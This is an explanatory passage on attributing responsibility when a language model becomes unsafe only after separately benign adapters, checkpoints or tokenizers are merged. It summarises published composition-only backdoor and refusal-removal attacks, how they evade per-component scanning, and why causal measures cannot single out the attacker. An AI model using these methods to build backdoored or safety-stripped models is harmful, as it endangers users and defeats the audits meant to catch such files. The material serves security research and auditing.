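# Plausible deniability and attribution when an AI vulnerability exists only in a combination of components

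## How AI models are assembled from other people's parts

An AI model that someone downloads and runs is often a composed model, which one person or company has built from components that several others published. The components may come from a large laboratory, a university group and an account with no real name attached. Researchers have shown that such components can each pass a safety test and still form an unsafe model together. Attribution is then difficult for an investigator because no single file is plainly malicious. A contributor who meant harm may have plausible deniability, meaning that they can give an innocent explanation that the available evidence cannot rule out. How well that explanation holds up depends on how people put models together and what records they leave.

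### The components

A stored language model is mostly a very large set of numbers called weights. When a user types a sentence, software turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights by multiplication and addition through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. A training program sets the weights by adjusting them slightly, over a great many examples, in whichever direction improves the predictions. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can tell from reading them what the model will do. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) therefore distinguishes trained artifacts, which include checkpoints, adapters and merged models, from components such as training scripts and configuration files. An auditor can infer the behaviour of a script or configuration file from its contents, but inspection alone does not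 reveal the behaviour of a trained artifact.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. A base model is the checkpoint that others start from, and it usually comes from a company that could pay for the training. Two large families of base models are Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The term is relative, because an adapter's base is whatever model its maker trained it on, which may already be somebody's fine-tune.

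Somebody makes a fine-tuned checkpoint by continuing a model's training on narrower material, such as medical dialogues or Italian text, and saving the whole set of weights again. An adapter serves the same purpose in a much smaller file, because it holds only the changes. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the full change would take nearly 17 million numbers, while two thin tables of width 16 take about 131,000.

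The remaining component is the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces called tokens and gives each one a number. The weights operate only on those numbers. The tokenizer and weights have to match because the same number may stand for different words in different vocabularies.

### The merge

To merge components is to combine their weights into one model. In the simplest case the merge is a weighted sum:

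W = W0 + a1·D1 + a2·D2

W0 stands for the base model's weights, and W for the composed model's weights. D1 and D2 are the changes that the first and second contributors' components make to the base weights. The composer chooses the numbers a1 and a2, which set how strongly each change counts. If the first component is an adapter, D1 comes from multiplying its two thin tables together and scaling the result. If it is a fine-tuned checkpoint with weights W1, the composer subtracts the base weights to get D1 = W1 − W0.

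Suppose a weight equals 0.50 in the base model, and the first component raises it by 0.04 while the second lowers it by 0.10. With both coefficients at 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.47. The merging software repeats this for every weight, and each further component adds a term. Some methods also trim small changes or resolve conflicts of sign before adding. Even so, *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool that tests a model's parentage, notes that every mainstream method yields a linear or nearly linear combination of the parents.

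The sum makes sense only if D1 and D2 are changes to the same W0. *Model Merging* (2026) requires every model in the merge to be a fine-tuned version of the same base model.

The composer's choice of coefficients can change a merged model's behaviour a good deal, even when the composer trains nothing. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, merged four public adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one each for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. When they added the four changes at full strength, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and the score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. When they added the same four changes at half strength, the model scored 70.5% on GSM8K and 56.1% on HumanEval.

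The composer also chooses which layers and tokenizer to use. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) used MergeKit, a common merging program, to stack layers from two models without averaging any weights. Each merged model took its input layer from one model, its output layer from the other, and its tokenizer from the base model.

### One assembly, from upload to user

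Suppose a firm that sells software to clinics wants a chatbot that answers patients in Spanish. A large company has already published a base model. One contributor has trained an adapter on medical dialogues, another has trained one on Spanish conversation, and both have uploaded their files to a registry, a service that hosts and distributes components (Hugging Face is the largest). Each contributor knows its own training data, reasons and file, but not who will download the file or what they will add to it.

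The registry receives the file, an account name, an upload time and, if the contributor writes one, a model card, which is a descriptive page with a metadata field for the base model. The registry can scan the file and count downloads, but it cannot see the training that produced the adapter or track copies once they have been downloaded.

The clinic firm is the composer. It picks the components, probably based on their cards and popularity, sets a1 and a2, and runs the merge, which creates W for the first time. Only the composer holds W at this point, so only the composer can test it. It knows only what the contributors' account pages show about them.

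The deployer runs the model for users and can log its inputs and outputs. Here the composer deploys its own model, and the patient sees only a chat window. If the composer had instead sold the merged file to a hospital, the hospital would have W but no separate D1 and D2 to examine, and would depend on the composer even to learn that there were two adapters.

Actual merges do combine strangers' work in this way. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), by Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, used twelve public fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each from a different account. Some of the account names point to a university or a company, while others show no affiliation.

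*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) observes that one organisation often holds several roles at once, upstream of some parties and downstream of others, and that responsibility fragments when many organisations jointly produce a system. If the clinic firm uploads W to the registry, it becomes a contributor to somebody else's merge. These chains can grow long. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced some model families on Hugging Face through nearly 40 generations.

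### How much parentage goes undeclared

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. The number had reached 2.9 million by July, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. Of the 967,002 repositories in Wu and colleagues' crawl that were at least six months old and not trivially small, only 66,909 had two or more likes. Likes are a poor proxy for scrutiny, but most components have probably had very little of it.

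Hugging Face (2026) reports that its 13 million users increasingly create their own fine-tuned models and adapters. A later report from the company, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models alone, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of LoRA adapters on Hugging Face in the hundreds of thousands.

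Merges are harder to count. Laufer and colleagues found them considerably rarer than fine-tunes, adapters and quantized copies (copies that store each weight at lower precision). In *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) measured a merging rate about 35 times higher among language models than among vision models. Both findings include only declared merges, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount.

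That reliance on declarations seriously weakens the record of lineage, meaning which models went into which. On Hugging Face, the base-model field is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir repeat the commonly cited figure that over 60% of models document no parentage, but Horwitz and colleagues, who made the measurement, found that approximately 60% of 1.5 million models had no documentation of any kind. They also had labels for only some 400,000 parent-child links. A model with a declared parent has at least one such link, so at most about 27% of the models could have declared a parent. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and have no parent to declare, so fewer models omit or conceal a real parent than lack a declared one, though nobody knows how many fewer.

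Laufer and colleagues found a model card for 67% of models, but a card need not name the model's parent. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen used a language model to sort the cards of over 800,000 models and then read 500 cards themselves. Many of the informative cards named only the base model at the root of the family and left out the model that the uploader had started from. They roughly estimated that fewer than 165,000 models, about one in five, had cards that named their true parent.

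An adapter's declared base model can also be wrong. Aharon and colleagues found an adapter offered for Llama 3.1 that its maker had trained on Llama 3. Including it and a second adapter that did almost nothing in a full-strength merge raised the loss on GSM8K from 9.2 to 21.7 percentage points, and the wrong base caused nearly all of the increase. Of 80 public adapters they drew at random, only 6 both matched the base model exactly and changed it enough to have an effect. Because even a neighbouring minor version counts as a mismatch, this result is a sign of untidy labelling and not evidence of malice.

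In the survey behind *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40.0% of people who publish models and 45.3% of those who build on them named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing a model's lineage. Both groups mostly verify a base model by its metadata and its publisher's reputation, and seldom by technical inspection. An investigator can therefore infer very little from a blank base-model field, because most publishers with nothing to hide leave it blank, as a careful attacker would.

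### Backdoors, scanning and the three questions

A backdoor is harmful behaviour that stays hidden until some condition is met. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs for months but insert a security hole whenever a request contains a particular phrase. Ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor because testers do not know the phrase.

The usual defence is to scan each component separately. A registry or composer checks each file for program code that should not be there. It may also attach each adapter to its base, feed the result a list of test inputs and record the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs on which a stated classifier judges the behaviour harmful. This procedure tests W0 + D1 and then W0 + D2, but not W0 + a1·D1 + a2·D2, which is the model that people will use. A registry could not easily test every combination in advance either. Liu,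 Je and colleagues ended up with 958 usable adapters for a single base model, which make 458,403 possible pairs, and each pair can be combined with different coefficients.

If harm occurs, attribution means finding out which files caused it, who made them, and whether the makers intended it. Each of these requires different evidence, and establishing one doesn't necessarily establish the next. People rarely notice this because, with an ordinary malicious file, one discovery tends to settle all three.

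Cesarano and Monperrus recall such a case from February 2024, when researchers disclosed that roughly one hundred models on Hugging Face carried code that ran on any machine that loaded them. This is possible because some file formats for weights can hold program instructions as well as numbers. One of these files could, for example, search the victim's disk for passwords and send them to an outside server. An analyst can read the instructions in the file, and a copy without them does no damage, which answers the first question. The registry records which account uploaded the file, and the server's address gives a second lead to the person. The intent is also clear, since nobody writes code to steal passwords by accident. The uploader may still reply that somebody stole the account, or that the file was a security demonstration, but these are specific claims that login records or correspondence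 can support or refute.

All of this depends on a payload that sits in one file and has no innocent use. In the published composition-only attacks, each adapter works as its card describes and the harm appears only in W, so an analyst who opens D1 or D2 finds no such payload.

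## How a vulnerability can exist only in the combination

Two files that each pass every test alone can make a model that fails when they are combined. Suppose a single score measures how firmly a chat model refuses dangerous requests, and the model refuses as long as the score stays above 5. The base model scores 10. Two contributors each publish an adapter that lowers the score by 4. Anyone who tests either adapter alone on the base model gets a score of 6, and the model still refuses. Someone who adds both gets 10 − 4 − 4 = 2, and the model complies.

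The adapters' effects add up, but the model's behaviour does not change in proportion. The base model can lose 5 points before its behaviour visibly changes, and each adapter removes 4. Either adapter alone has no visible effect, but together they remove 8 points, which is enough to change the behaviour. Both adapters contribute equally, so investigators trying to divide the blame can't use these numbers to single out one as the cause.

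Whether the merged model fails also depends on the coefficients the composer chooses. At half strength, the two adapters together subtract only 4 points, and the model still refuses. It starts to fail when both coefficients reach 0.625. One adapter applied alone at 1.5 times its normal strength leaves 10 − 6 = 4 points, so the model fails even without the second adapter. An adapter's safety therefore depends on its strength, the base model and the other adapters merged with it.

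The two changes do not have to be equal. If one adapter lowers the score by 4.9, the model still passes with 5.1. The next adapter only needs to lower the score by 0.2 for the model to fail, and its contributor may have done nothing unusual.

### Why real models are less simple

No real model has a single refusal score. A chat model may refuse one request and answer a close variant, so its attack success rate can rise gradually, while the toy model's would jump all at once.

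Effects can also multiply, because each layer of a model works on the output of the layer before it. If one adapter doubles some signal in an early layer and another doubles it in a later layer, the composed model has four times the original signal. Adding the two separate increases to the original would give only three times.

*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) varied the strength of each adapter in a harmful pair. As either adapter approached full strength, the model became gradually more likely to produce harmful text, but its likelihood of refusing hardly changed. Refusals collapsed only when both adapters were present. In the toy example's terms, an auditor who measured refusals would have recorded something like 10, 10 and 2 instead of 6, 6 and 2, so testing each adapter separately would not have shown that the margin was shrinking.

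### Attacks with and without a trigger

Some composition-only attacks still need a trigger, a particular pattern in the input that sets off the harmful behaviour. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, built one called MergeBackdoor, which combines whole fine-tuned checkpoints. They tested it on image classifiers (ViT), text classifiers (BERT) and large language models, using 12 datasets that included handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. A typical merge joined two models for different datasets.

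Wang and colleagues measured how often an input containing the trigger received the label the attacker had chosen. Before merging, the trigger did no better than random guessing, or about one hit in ten on a dataset with ten classes. After merging, it succeeded nearly every time. The effect held under four merging methods and in merges of more than two models. In their conference slides, they compare the attack to "mentos and coke", which foam over only when mixed, and contrast it with "beer and sewage", where one foul ingredient spoils the whole.

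A trigger at least gives investigators a lead, because whoever sent it to the deployed model probably knew what it would do, and the deployer may have logged the request.

Ding's attack removes that lead because it has no trigger. Once a user has loaded both adapters, the model answers plainly worded harmful requests that the base model would refuse, whoever sends them. One adapter is for writing in a Shakespearean style and the other is for school mathematics, and both do their advertised jobs. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, fell from 15.9 to 5.6 on Shakespearean text with the style adapter, and from 3.5 to 2.0 on mathematics problems with the mathematics adapter.

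Ding tested the pair on three chat models with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. HarmBench comes with its own classifier, which judged the following shares of answers harmful:

| Model | Base only | With style adapter | With mathematics adapter | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% |

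On AdvBench, an easier collection, the same classifier scored each adapter alone at 0% and the pairs at between 80.4% and 91.1%. Ding had used other AdvBench requests to make the adapters, so the HarmBench results better show how far the effect generalizes. The composed models also remained useful. Llama3-8B scored 67.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with both adapters and 67.8% without them, so a composer who checked only that the merge worked would have found nothing wrong.

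Merging in general might have weakened the refusals, so Ding also merged each adapter with a different partner. On Llama3-8B, an independent coding adapter scored 16.0% on the same harm measure by itself, 16.4% with the style adapter and 4.3% with the mathematics adapter. These results suggest that the failure depended on the particular pair, though they come from a single substitute partner.

The coding adapter in the control was not part of the attack, yet it raised the rate well above the base model's 5.6%, while each of the colluding adapters lowered it. Anyone who ranked the three files by their separate scores would have suspected the wrong contributor.

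Ding then spread the harmful change over more adapters, again on Llama3-8B. A single adapter that did all the harm scored 52.5%, and a scan would very probably catch it. Two colluding adapters averaged 1.3% when tested alone and scored 60.5% together. With three, the figures were 0.6% and 65.4%, and with four they were 0.5% and 65.1%.

The attacker gains little from adding files beyond the second or third, and reaches somewhat fewer users, because each user has to load the complete set. Ding suggests that an uploader could present the adapters as a suite or recommend in the model card that people use them together.

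### Altered checkpoints and transplanted tokenizers

An attacker can also start from chat models that other people have published. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, TrojanMerge, which also has no trigger. The researchers took two published chat models from each of three families (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral), altered some of the weights in both, and merged the altered pair. The merged models gave harmful answers to 71.9% of AdvBench requests for Llama 2, 81.0% for Llama 3 and 85.4% for Mistral. When the same models were merged unaltered, the rates were 1.9%, 3.1% and 24.0%.

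These are close to best-case figures for an attacker, because Li and colleagues searched for the highest-scoring merge settings except where they specified the settings themselves. The settings made a large difference. When they scaled the combined change to 0.4 of its full strength or less, the attack had little effect, with the Llama 3 merge at 20.0%. Harm rose sharply at around 0.6 and peaked at full strength. The toy example follows much the same pattern, though it is a coincidence that its threshold, 0.625, is so close to 0.6.

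The balance between the two models also mattered. The Mistral merge scored 84.8% with a 60:40 mix and 46.9% with a 90:10 mix, so this kind of attacker depends on a composer who blends the two models fairly evenly and near full strength. The merging method mattered less. Each of the four methods averaged between 73.6% and 79.4% across the three families.

A vulnerability can also arise through the tokenizer. Composers sometimes give a base model the vocabulary of another model, the donor, so that they can combine models from different families. The base has no weights for tokens that only the donor has, so the transplant software must construct them. It expresses the donor's weights for each new token as a mixture of the donor's weights for tokens that both models share, then mixes the base's weights for those shared tokens in the same proportions.

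In *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that this recipe can give very different results in the two models. Suppose two shared tokens have nearly identical numbers in the donor and very different ones in the base. A mixture that subtracts one from the other will be close to zero in the donor and large in the base. An attacker who controls only the donor's vocabulary can therefore add a token that the donor almost never produces but the base produces often after the transplant.

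The transplant itself activates this weakness, and ordinary prompts are enough to reveal it. The harm is an unwanted token in the model's answers, not a loss of refusals, and Liu and colleagues measured the share of answers in which the token appeared. The user may see endless repetition, an insult in the middle of a mathematics solution, or a covert tag, depending on the two models and the text the attacker attaches to the token.

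Liu and colleagues built such tokens for 65 donor-base pairs. In 10 of a set of 20 pairs of small models, the token appeared in at least 50% of the base's answers on one or more sets of prompts, but in no more than 5% of the donor's. The attack's success thus depends heavily on which models are paired. One donor, Gemma-2-2B, worked against 13 bases from five model families. The token appeared in more than 99% of answers from eight of those bases, and in no more than 3% of the donor's answers on any set of prompts. Each base needed its own added token, but they argue that an attacker could prepare tokens for several popular bases in advance and publish them in one donor.

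### How benign the components are

A component is benign in isolation only by the tests that somebody has applied to it, and the four studies support the claim to different degrees. It is weakest for TrojanMerge. Li and colleagues report the following scores for each model before and after they altered it:

| Model | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
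| Llama 2 chat model | 3.1% | 26.3% | 46.8% | 39.2% |
| Tulu 2 (Llama 2 family) | 8.1% | 29.0% | 51.7% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3 chat model | 1.0% | 23.3% | 65.6% | 57.1% |
| Tulu 3 (Llama 3 family) | 1.9% | 3.1% | 65.0% | 59.7% |
| Mistral chat model | 25.0% | 23.1% | 64.1% | 48.1% |
| OpenChat (Mistral family) | 21.9% | 26.2% | 64.1% | 49.7% |

Li and colleagues describe the altered models as comparable in safety to the originals. That is reasonable for Tulu 3 and the two Mistral models, but hard to accept for the Llama 2 chat model, whose rate of harmful answers rose more than eightfold, or the Llama 3 chat model, whose rate rose from 1.0% to 23.3%.

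The Mistral models show little change in safety but lost 14 to 16 points on MMLU. Each altered model therefore showed some visible change, though Tulu 3's harm score rose by only 1.2 points and its knowledge score fell by only 5.3.

An investigator can see these traces only by comparing the altered model with its original. The originals were public in this experiment, but someone who had only the altered Llama 2 chat model would find a score of 26.3%, close to the untouched Mistral chat model's 25.0%. A contributor could also plausibly reply that ordinary fine-tuning had weakened the refusals, since Ding's innocent coding adapter nearly tripled the base model's rate.

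Ding's own adapters fit the description better, but the numbers depend on the classifier. LlamaGuard 3, another program that judges whether an answer is harmful, gave Llama3-8B 26.4% on HarmBench with no adapter, 16.0% and 21.6% with the single adapters, and 90.4% with the pair. The score jumps for the pair under both classifiers, but the level that counts as benign differs, because the first classifier gave the same single adapters 0.9% and 1.6%. A registry's pass mark therefore means little unless the registry also names the classifier.

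MergeBackdoor has the cleanest components by its own measure, because their backdoors perform only at chance before merging, which is the minimum possible. Wang and colleagues also report that the detectors they tried, including those given the most information, failed to identify the models before merging.

In the tokenizer attack, the donor behaves normally, but its vocabulary contains a token that the original donor lacks. Comparing the two vocabularies would reveal the addition, but many honest contributors also add tokens.

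### When one component carries the backdoor

In an older type of attack on merging, one bad component makes the merged model unsafe, and the attacker's main difficulty is that merging dilutes the harm. In the toy example, an adapter that lowers the score by 8 is plainly unsafe on its own, because it leaves the model at 2. When the adapter is merged at half strength, the model scores 6 and refuses. The harm is greatest in the separate adapter and weaker after merging, which is the reverse of a composition-only vulnerability.

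Zhang, Chi and colleagues (*BadMerging*, 2024) measured this dilution in image classifiers. Existing backdoors worked almost every time in the model that carried them, but less than 20% of the time after that model was merged with others. They then designed a backdoor to survive merging, and it worked more than 90% of the time even though the attacker supplied only one of the models and the other providers were honest.

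In one version of the attack, the merged model fails at a task that another provider's model was built for. The attacker contributes a model that recognises everyday objects, and an honest provider contributes one that reads traffic signs. The trigger makes the merged model read a speed-limit sign as a stop sign. An investigator who started from the failing task would look first at the honest provider.

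Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, did something similar with language models. On Llama-3-8B, their trigger worked in 100% of tests both on the uploaded model and after the simplest kind of merge, and in roughly 92% to 97% of tests after three other kinds. The success rate of an ordinary backdoor they tested for comparison fell from 100% to zero. *RogueMerge* (2026) extends the approach from a single kind of backdoor to a broad range of threats, again with one malicious model from the attacker.

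This makes it easier to establish which file caused the harm. An investigator who knows the trigger can run it on each uploaded model separately, and in the attack by Yuan and colleagues, the malicious model responds every time. The same test would find nothing in the components of MergeBackdoor.

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires altering only one model, which is then merged with specialised models that have not been tampered with. Alone, the altered model gave no harmful answers to 120 test requests, with or without the attack's trigger. After merging, the models gave harmful answers to between 86% and 96% of the requests when the trigger was present, across three model families and three merging methods. Without the trigger, they answered at most 18% of the requests harmfully.

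The toy adapter that leaves the score at 5.1 is a fair illustration of this attack. Chen and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that such a model must lie no further from the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour than a merge can move it. The other contributors' changes then push it across.

### Who could have made the components

A vulnerability that exists only in a combination of components can arise in four ways. One author may have made all the components that cause it and published them from several accounts. Several authors may have agreed to create it. One attacker may have exploited a component whose author knew nothing about the attack. Or the vulnerability may be an accident.

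Wang and colleagues trained the MergeBackdoor models jointly, Ding's Colluding LoRA assumes a single adversary who uploads all the adapters, and Li and colleagues altered both models in each TrojanMerge pair. All three attacks fit the scenario in which one author hides behind several accounts.

The same three attacks are equally consistent with an agreement between uploaders. The files would be identical whether one person uploaded them all or two people divided the uploads between them, so no test of the weights could show which happened. Finding out would require evidence about the user accounts and the people who used them, such as login records or messages.

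In TrojanMerge, the attacker starts from models that other organisations released. A truthful model card on the altered copy would name those organisations as its source, even though they did not make the alteration.

The tokenizer attack is a case of one attacker exploiting an unaware author. The attacker adds an entry to the donor's vocabulary, and the organisation that published the base model has no part in it, though its model is the one that misbehaves.

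The attack by Chen and colleagues fits this account even more closely, because the attacker doesn't need to know which models the composer will add. They point out that MergeBackdoor assumes the attacker controls all the models. BadMerging and Merge Hijacking also involve one attacker among honest contributors, but in both, the attacker's file contains a working backdoor before anyone merges it.

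An attacker may not even need to alter a file. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) describes an attacker who searches a public collection of skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. The attacker looks for two skills that each pass vetting but carry out a malicious task when an agent uses them together.

In all of these studies, researchers built or sought out the harmful combination, so none demonstrates an accident. Their control experiments give some indication of what happens by chance, and no control came near the rates of the deliberate attacks. The unaltered merges in Li and colleagues' work scored at most 24.0%, in a family whose separate models already scored 21.9% and 25.0%. The unaltered merges in Chen and colleagues' work stayed below 7%, and Ding's mismatched pairs reached at most 16.4%.

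Chen and colleagues also argue that ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to leave a model in the fragile position their attack needs, but they infer this from their theorem and did not measure how often it happens. A handful of controls is a small sample compared with the hundreds of thousands of adapters on Hugging Face. A modest accidental loss of safety is plausible, since one innocent coding adapter caused one on its own. A jump from about 1% to 60% is much harder to attribute to chance, but nobody has yet tested enough ordinary combinations to say how rare such a jump is.

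## Why causal tests do not single out a contributor

An investigator who holds the base model and both adapters can rebuild the merged model with parts left out and measure how its behaviour changes. These experiments can show which files the harm depends on, but a larger effect from one adapter does not make its contributor the likelier attacker. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have developed several precise ways to measure what a part contributes to an outcome, and Ding's results for a colluding pair are complete enough to apply them to. None of these measures distinguishes an attacker from an unaware author whose adapter the attacker exploited.

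### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, an act is a cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) traces the idea to at least David Hume in 1748 and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, which are civil claims for injury.

With both of Ding's adapters, Llama3-8B gave harmful answers to 60.5% of the HarmBench requests. The rate fell to 1.6% without the style adapter and to 0.9% without the mathematics adapter. Removing either adapter prevents nearly all the harmful answers, so both are but-for causes.

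Under a but-for test, each adapter is a cause of the harm, but so are many other things. The adapters do nothing without a base model, and if the composer had not merged them, users would have had a model that refused. The registry that hosted the files may also count as a cause, unless the composer could have found them elsewhere. An investigator who applies the test consistently ends up with a list of everything the harm depended on, including the publisher of the base model.

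Someone harmed by one answer would have to apply the test to that answer, not to the overall rate. Without the style adapter, 1.6% of requests still get a harmful answer, so in a few cases the adapter may have made no difference. The investigator can check by replaying the logged request with each adapter left out in turn.

### The Shapley value

The but-for test gives only a yes or a no for each part. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the members of a group, gives each part a number. One starts with none of the parts, adds them one at a time, and records how much the outcome changes as each goes in. The changes depend on the order, so one repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. For a part i among n parts:

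share of i = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that excludes i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The function v gives the measured outcome, here the percentage of harmful answers. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the parts in which exactly those in S come before i.

Two adapters allow only two orders. The base model starts at 5.6%, and the changes in percentage points are:

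| Order of adding | Change from style adapter | Change from mathematics adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Style first | −4.7 | +59.6 |
| Mathematics first | +58.9 | −4.0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 27.1 | 27.8 |

The two shares add up to 54.9 percentage points, the whole rise from 5.6% to 60.5%. In each order, the first adapter added makes the model slightly safer and the second appears to cause all the harm. Averaging removes the effect of order, which is better than blaming whoever supplied the adapter that the composer added last.

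A further calculation explains why the shares are so close. If the adapters' separate effects simply added up, the pair would score 5.6 − 4.7 − 4.0 = −3.1%, which is impossible for a rate but shows the direction. The pair actually scored 60.5%. The gap is the interaction term:

60.5 − 0.9 − 1.6 + 5.6 = 63.6 points

The interaction is larger than the entire 54.9-point rise because it also offsets the adapters' separate effects, which together reduced the harm by 8.7 points. All of the increase therefore comes from the combination, and neither file has a harmful effect of its own that an investigator could assign to its author. The Shapley formula splits the interaction equally, giving 31.8 points to each adapter, and then adds each one's separate effect. The near-equal shares follow from that rule and do not show that the two contributors were equally involved.

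With two parts, the difference between the shares always equals the difference between the adapters' separate scores, here 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7 points. The calculation therefore distinguishes the contributors only by how their adapters behave alone, and both adapters passed when tested alone. If an attacker made their own adapter a little safer in isolation and the other scores stayed the same, its share would fall and the other contributor's would rise by the same amount.

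The ranking is also unstable. On the same model, LlamaGuard 3, the second classifier Ding used, gives the mathematics adapter a share of 34.8 points and the style adapter 29.2, which widens the mathematics adapter's lead from 0.7 to 5.6 points. Under the original classifier, the style adapter leads on the other two base models, with 23.9 points against 20.8 on Gemma2-2B and 31.8 against 25.3 on Qwen2.5-7B. Ding built the pairs by the same method each time, so the change of leader can't reflect a difference in blame.

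The shares also depend on what the investigator counts as a part. Suppose the investigator counts the composer's decision to merge as a third part, and users would get the plain base model without it. The style adapter's share then falls to about 18.9 points and the mathematics adapter's to 19.2. The composer gets 16.9, even though the composer may have acted in good faith.

An attacker could also make each file look less important by spreading the attack over more files. Ding's versions with three and four colluding adapters scored 65.4% and 65.1%. Since Shapley values must add up to the whole rise, the average share per adapter falls from 27.5 points with two adapters to 19.9 with three and 14.9 with four.

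The interaction term is probably more useful to an investigator than the shares. It is 63.6 points for the colluding pair. The same formula gives 5.1 points for the style adapter and −7.7 for the mathematics adapter when each is merged with an unrelated coding adapter, as Ding did. This is good evidence about which files fail together, but it applies to the pair and doesn't implicate one author more than the other.

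### Actual causation and degrees of responsibility

The but-for test can also miss causes. Suppose a composer adds three adapters to the toy model, which starts with a score of 10 and refuses dangerous requests when its score is above 5. Each adapter lowers the score by 4, so the merged model scores −2 and complies. If any one adapter were removed, the model would score 2 and still comply, so none of the adapters is a but-for cause, even though together they caused the failure.

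Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, proposed a definition of actual causation that handles such cases. It starts from a causal model, meaning a list of variables and equations that state how each depends on the others. For Ding's pair, the variables could record whether each adapter is present and whether the composer merges them, and the equation would make the failure occur only if all three hold. As Halpern sets it out, an event is then a cause of an outcome under three conditions:

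1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other variables, possibly different from the real one, in which changing the event changes the outcome. Restoring the event must bring the outcome back, even if some of the other variables return to their real values.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous. Uploading an adapter and sneezing is not a cause if uploading the adapter is enough.

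In the three-adapter case, if the third adapter were absent, the failure would depend on the first, since the model would score 2 with it and 6 without it. The first adapter is therefore a cause, and by the same argument so are the other two.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) is stricter, and allows the other variables to be held only at their actual values. Under that version, preventing the failure requires removing two adapters at once, so each pair is a cause and a single adapter is only part of one. According to the paper, there is no convincing way to prove that any such definition is the right one. The choice matters little for attribution here, because the three adapters have the same status under either version.

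Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* replaces the yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility. If k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on a given part, that part's degree is 1/(k + 1). In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning vote is already decisive, so it has a degree of 1.

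Each adapter in the three-part case has a degree of 1/2, because one other adapter must be removed before it becomes decisive. In Ding's pair, nothing else has to change, so each adapter has a degree of 1, as does the composer's decision to merge. The degrees measure how close each part came to being decisive, not its share of a total. When the harm requires every part, each part therefore has the maximum degree.

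A small contribution can count as much as a large one. In the toy example, one adapter lowers the score by 4.9 and the other by 0.2, but the failure occurs only with both, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Halpern acknowledges that the definition is naive in some respects and considers giving the variables weights, but someone would then have to justify the weights.

Whether a contributor counts as a cause can also depend on how finely the model describes people's options. Halpern discusses an example from the legal scholar Richard Wright, in which two factories discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the larger polluter's only options in the model are to discharge all 15 units or none, the smaller one is not a cause, because its discharge never makes a difference. If discharging 4 units is also an option, the smaller one is a cause, since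 4 + 13 exceeds 14 and 4 alone does not.

The same is true of merging, because the composer sets the coefficients. Suppose one adapter lowers the toy score by 6, which is enough to break the model alone, and an innocent contributor's adapter lowers it by 4. The innocent adapter isn't a cause if the composer can only include the harmful adapter or leave it out. It is a cause if the composer could also have merged the harmful adapter at half strength, because the model would then score 7 without the innocent adapter and 3 with it. Composers do choose fractional strengths, so it is hard to reject a description that allows them, and that description makes the innocent adapter a cause with a degree of 1/2.

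Halpern regards this dependence on the causal model as an advantage because it makes people argue openly about which description of the world is better. That seems right, but it also means that an investigator who reports a degree of responsibility has to defend the choice of variables. Only variables whose values the equations determine can be causes, so the base model can be a cause if the investigator includes it as such a variable, but not if the investigator treats it as background.

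### The same result for different authors

The calculations so far all use what the model does with various parts present or absent. The Shapley formula uses a table of scores, and the Halpern-Pearl definition uses equations and a statement of which parts were actually there. Neither takes into account what anyone knew or wanted.

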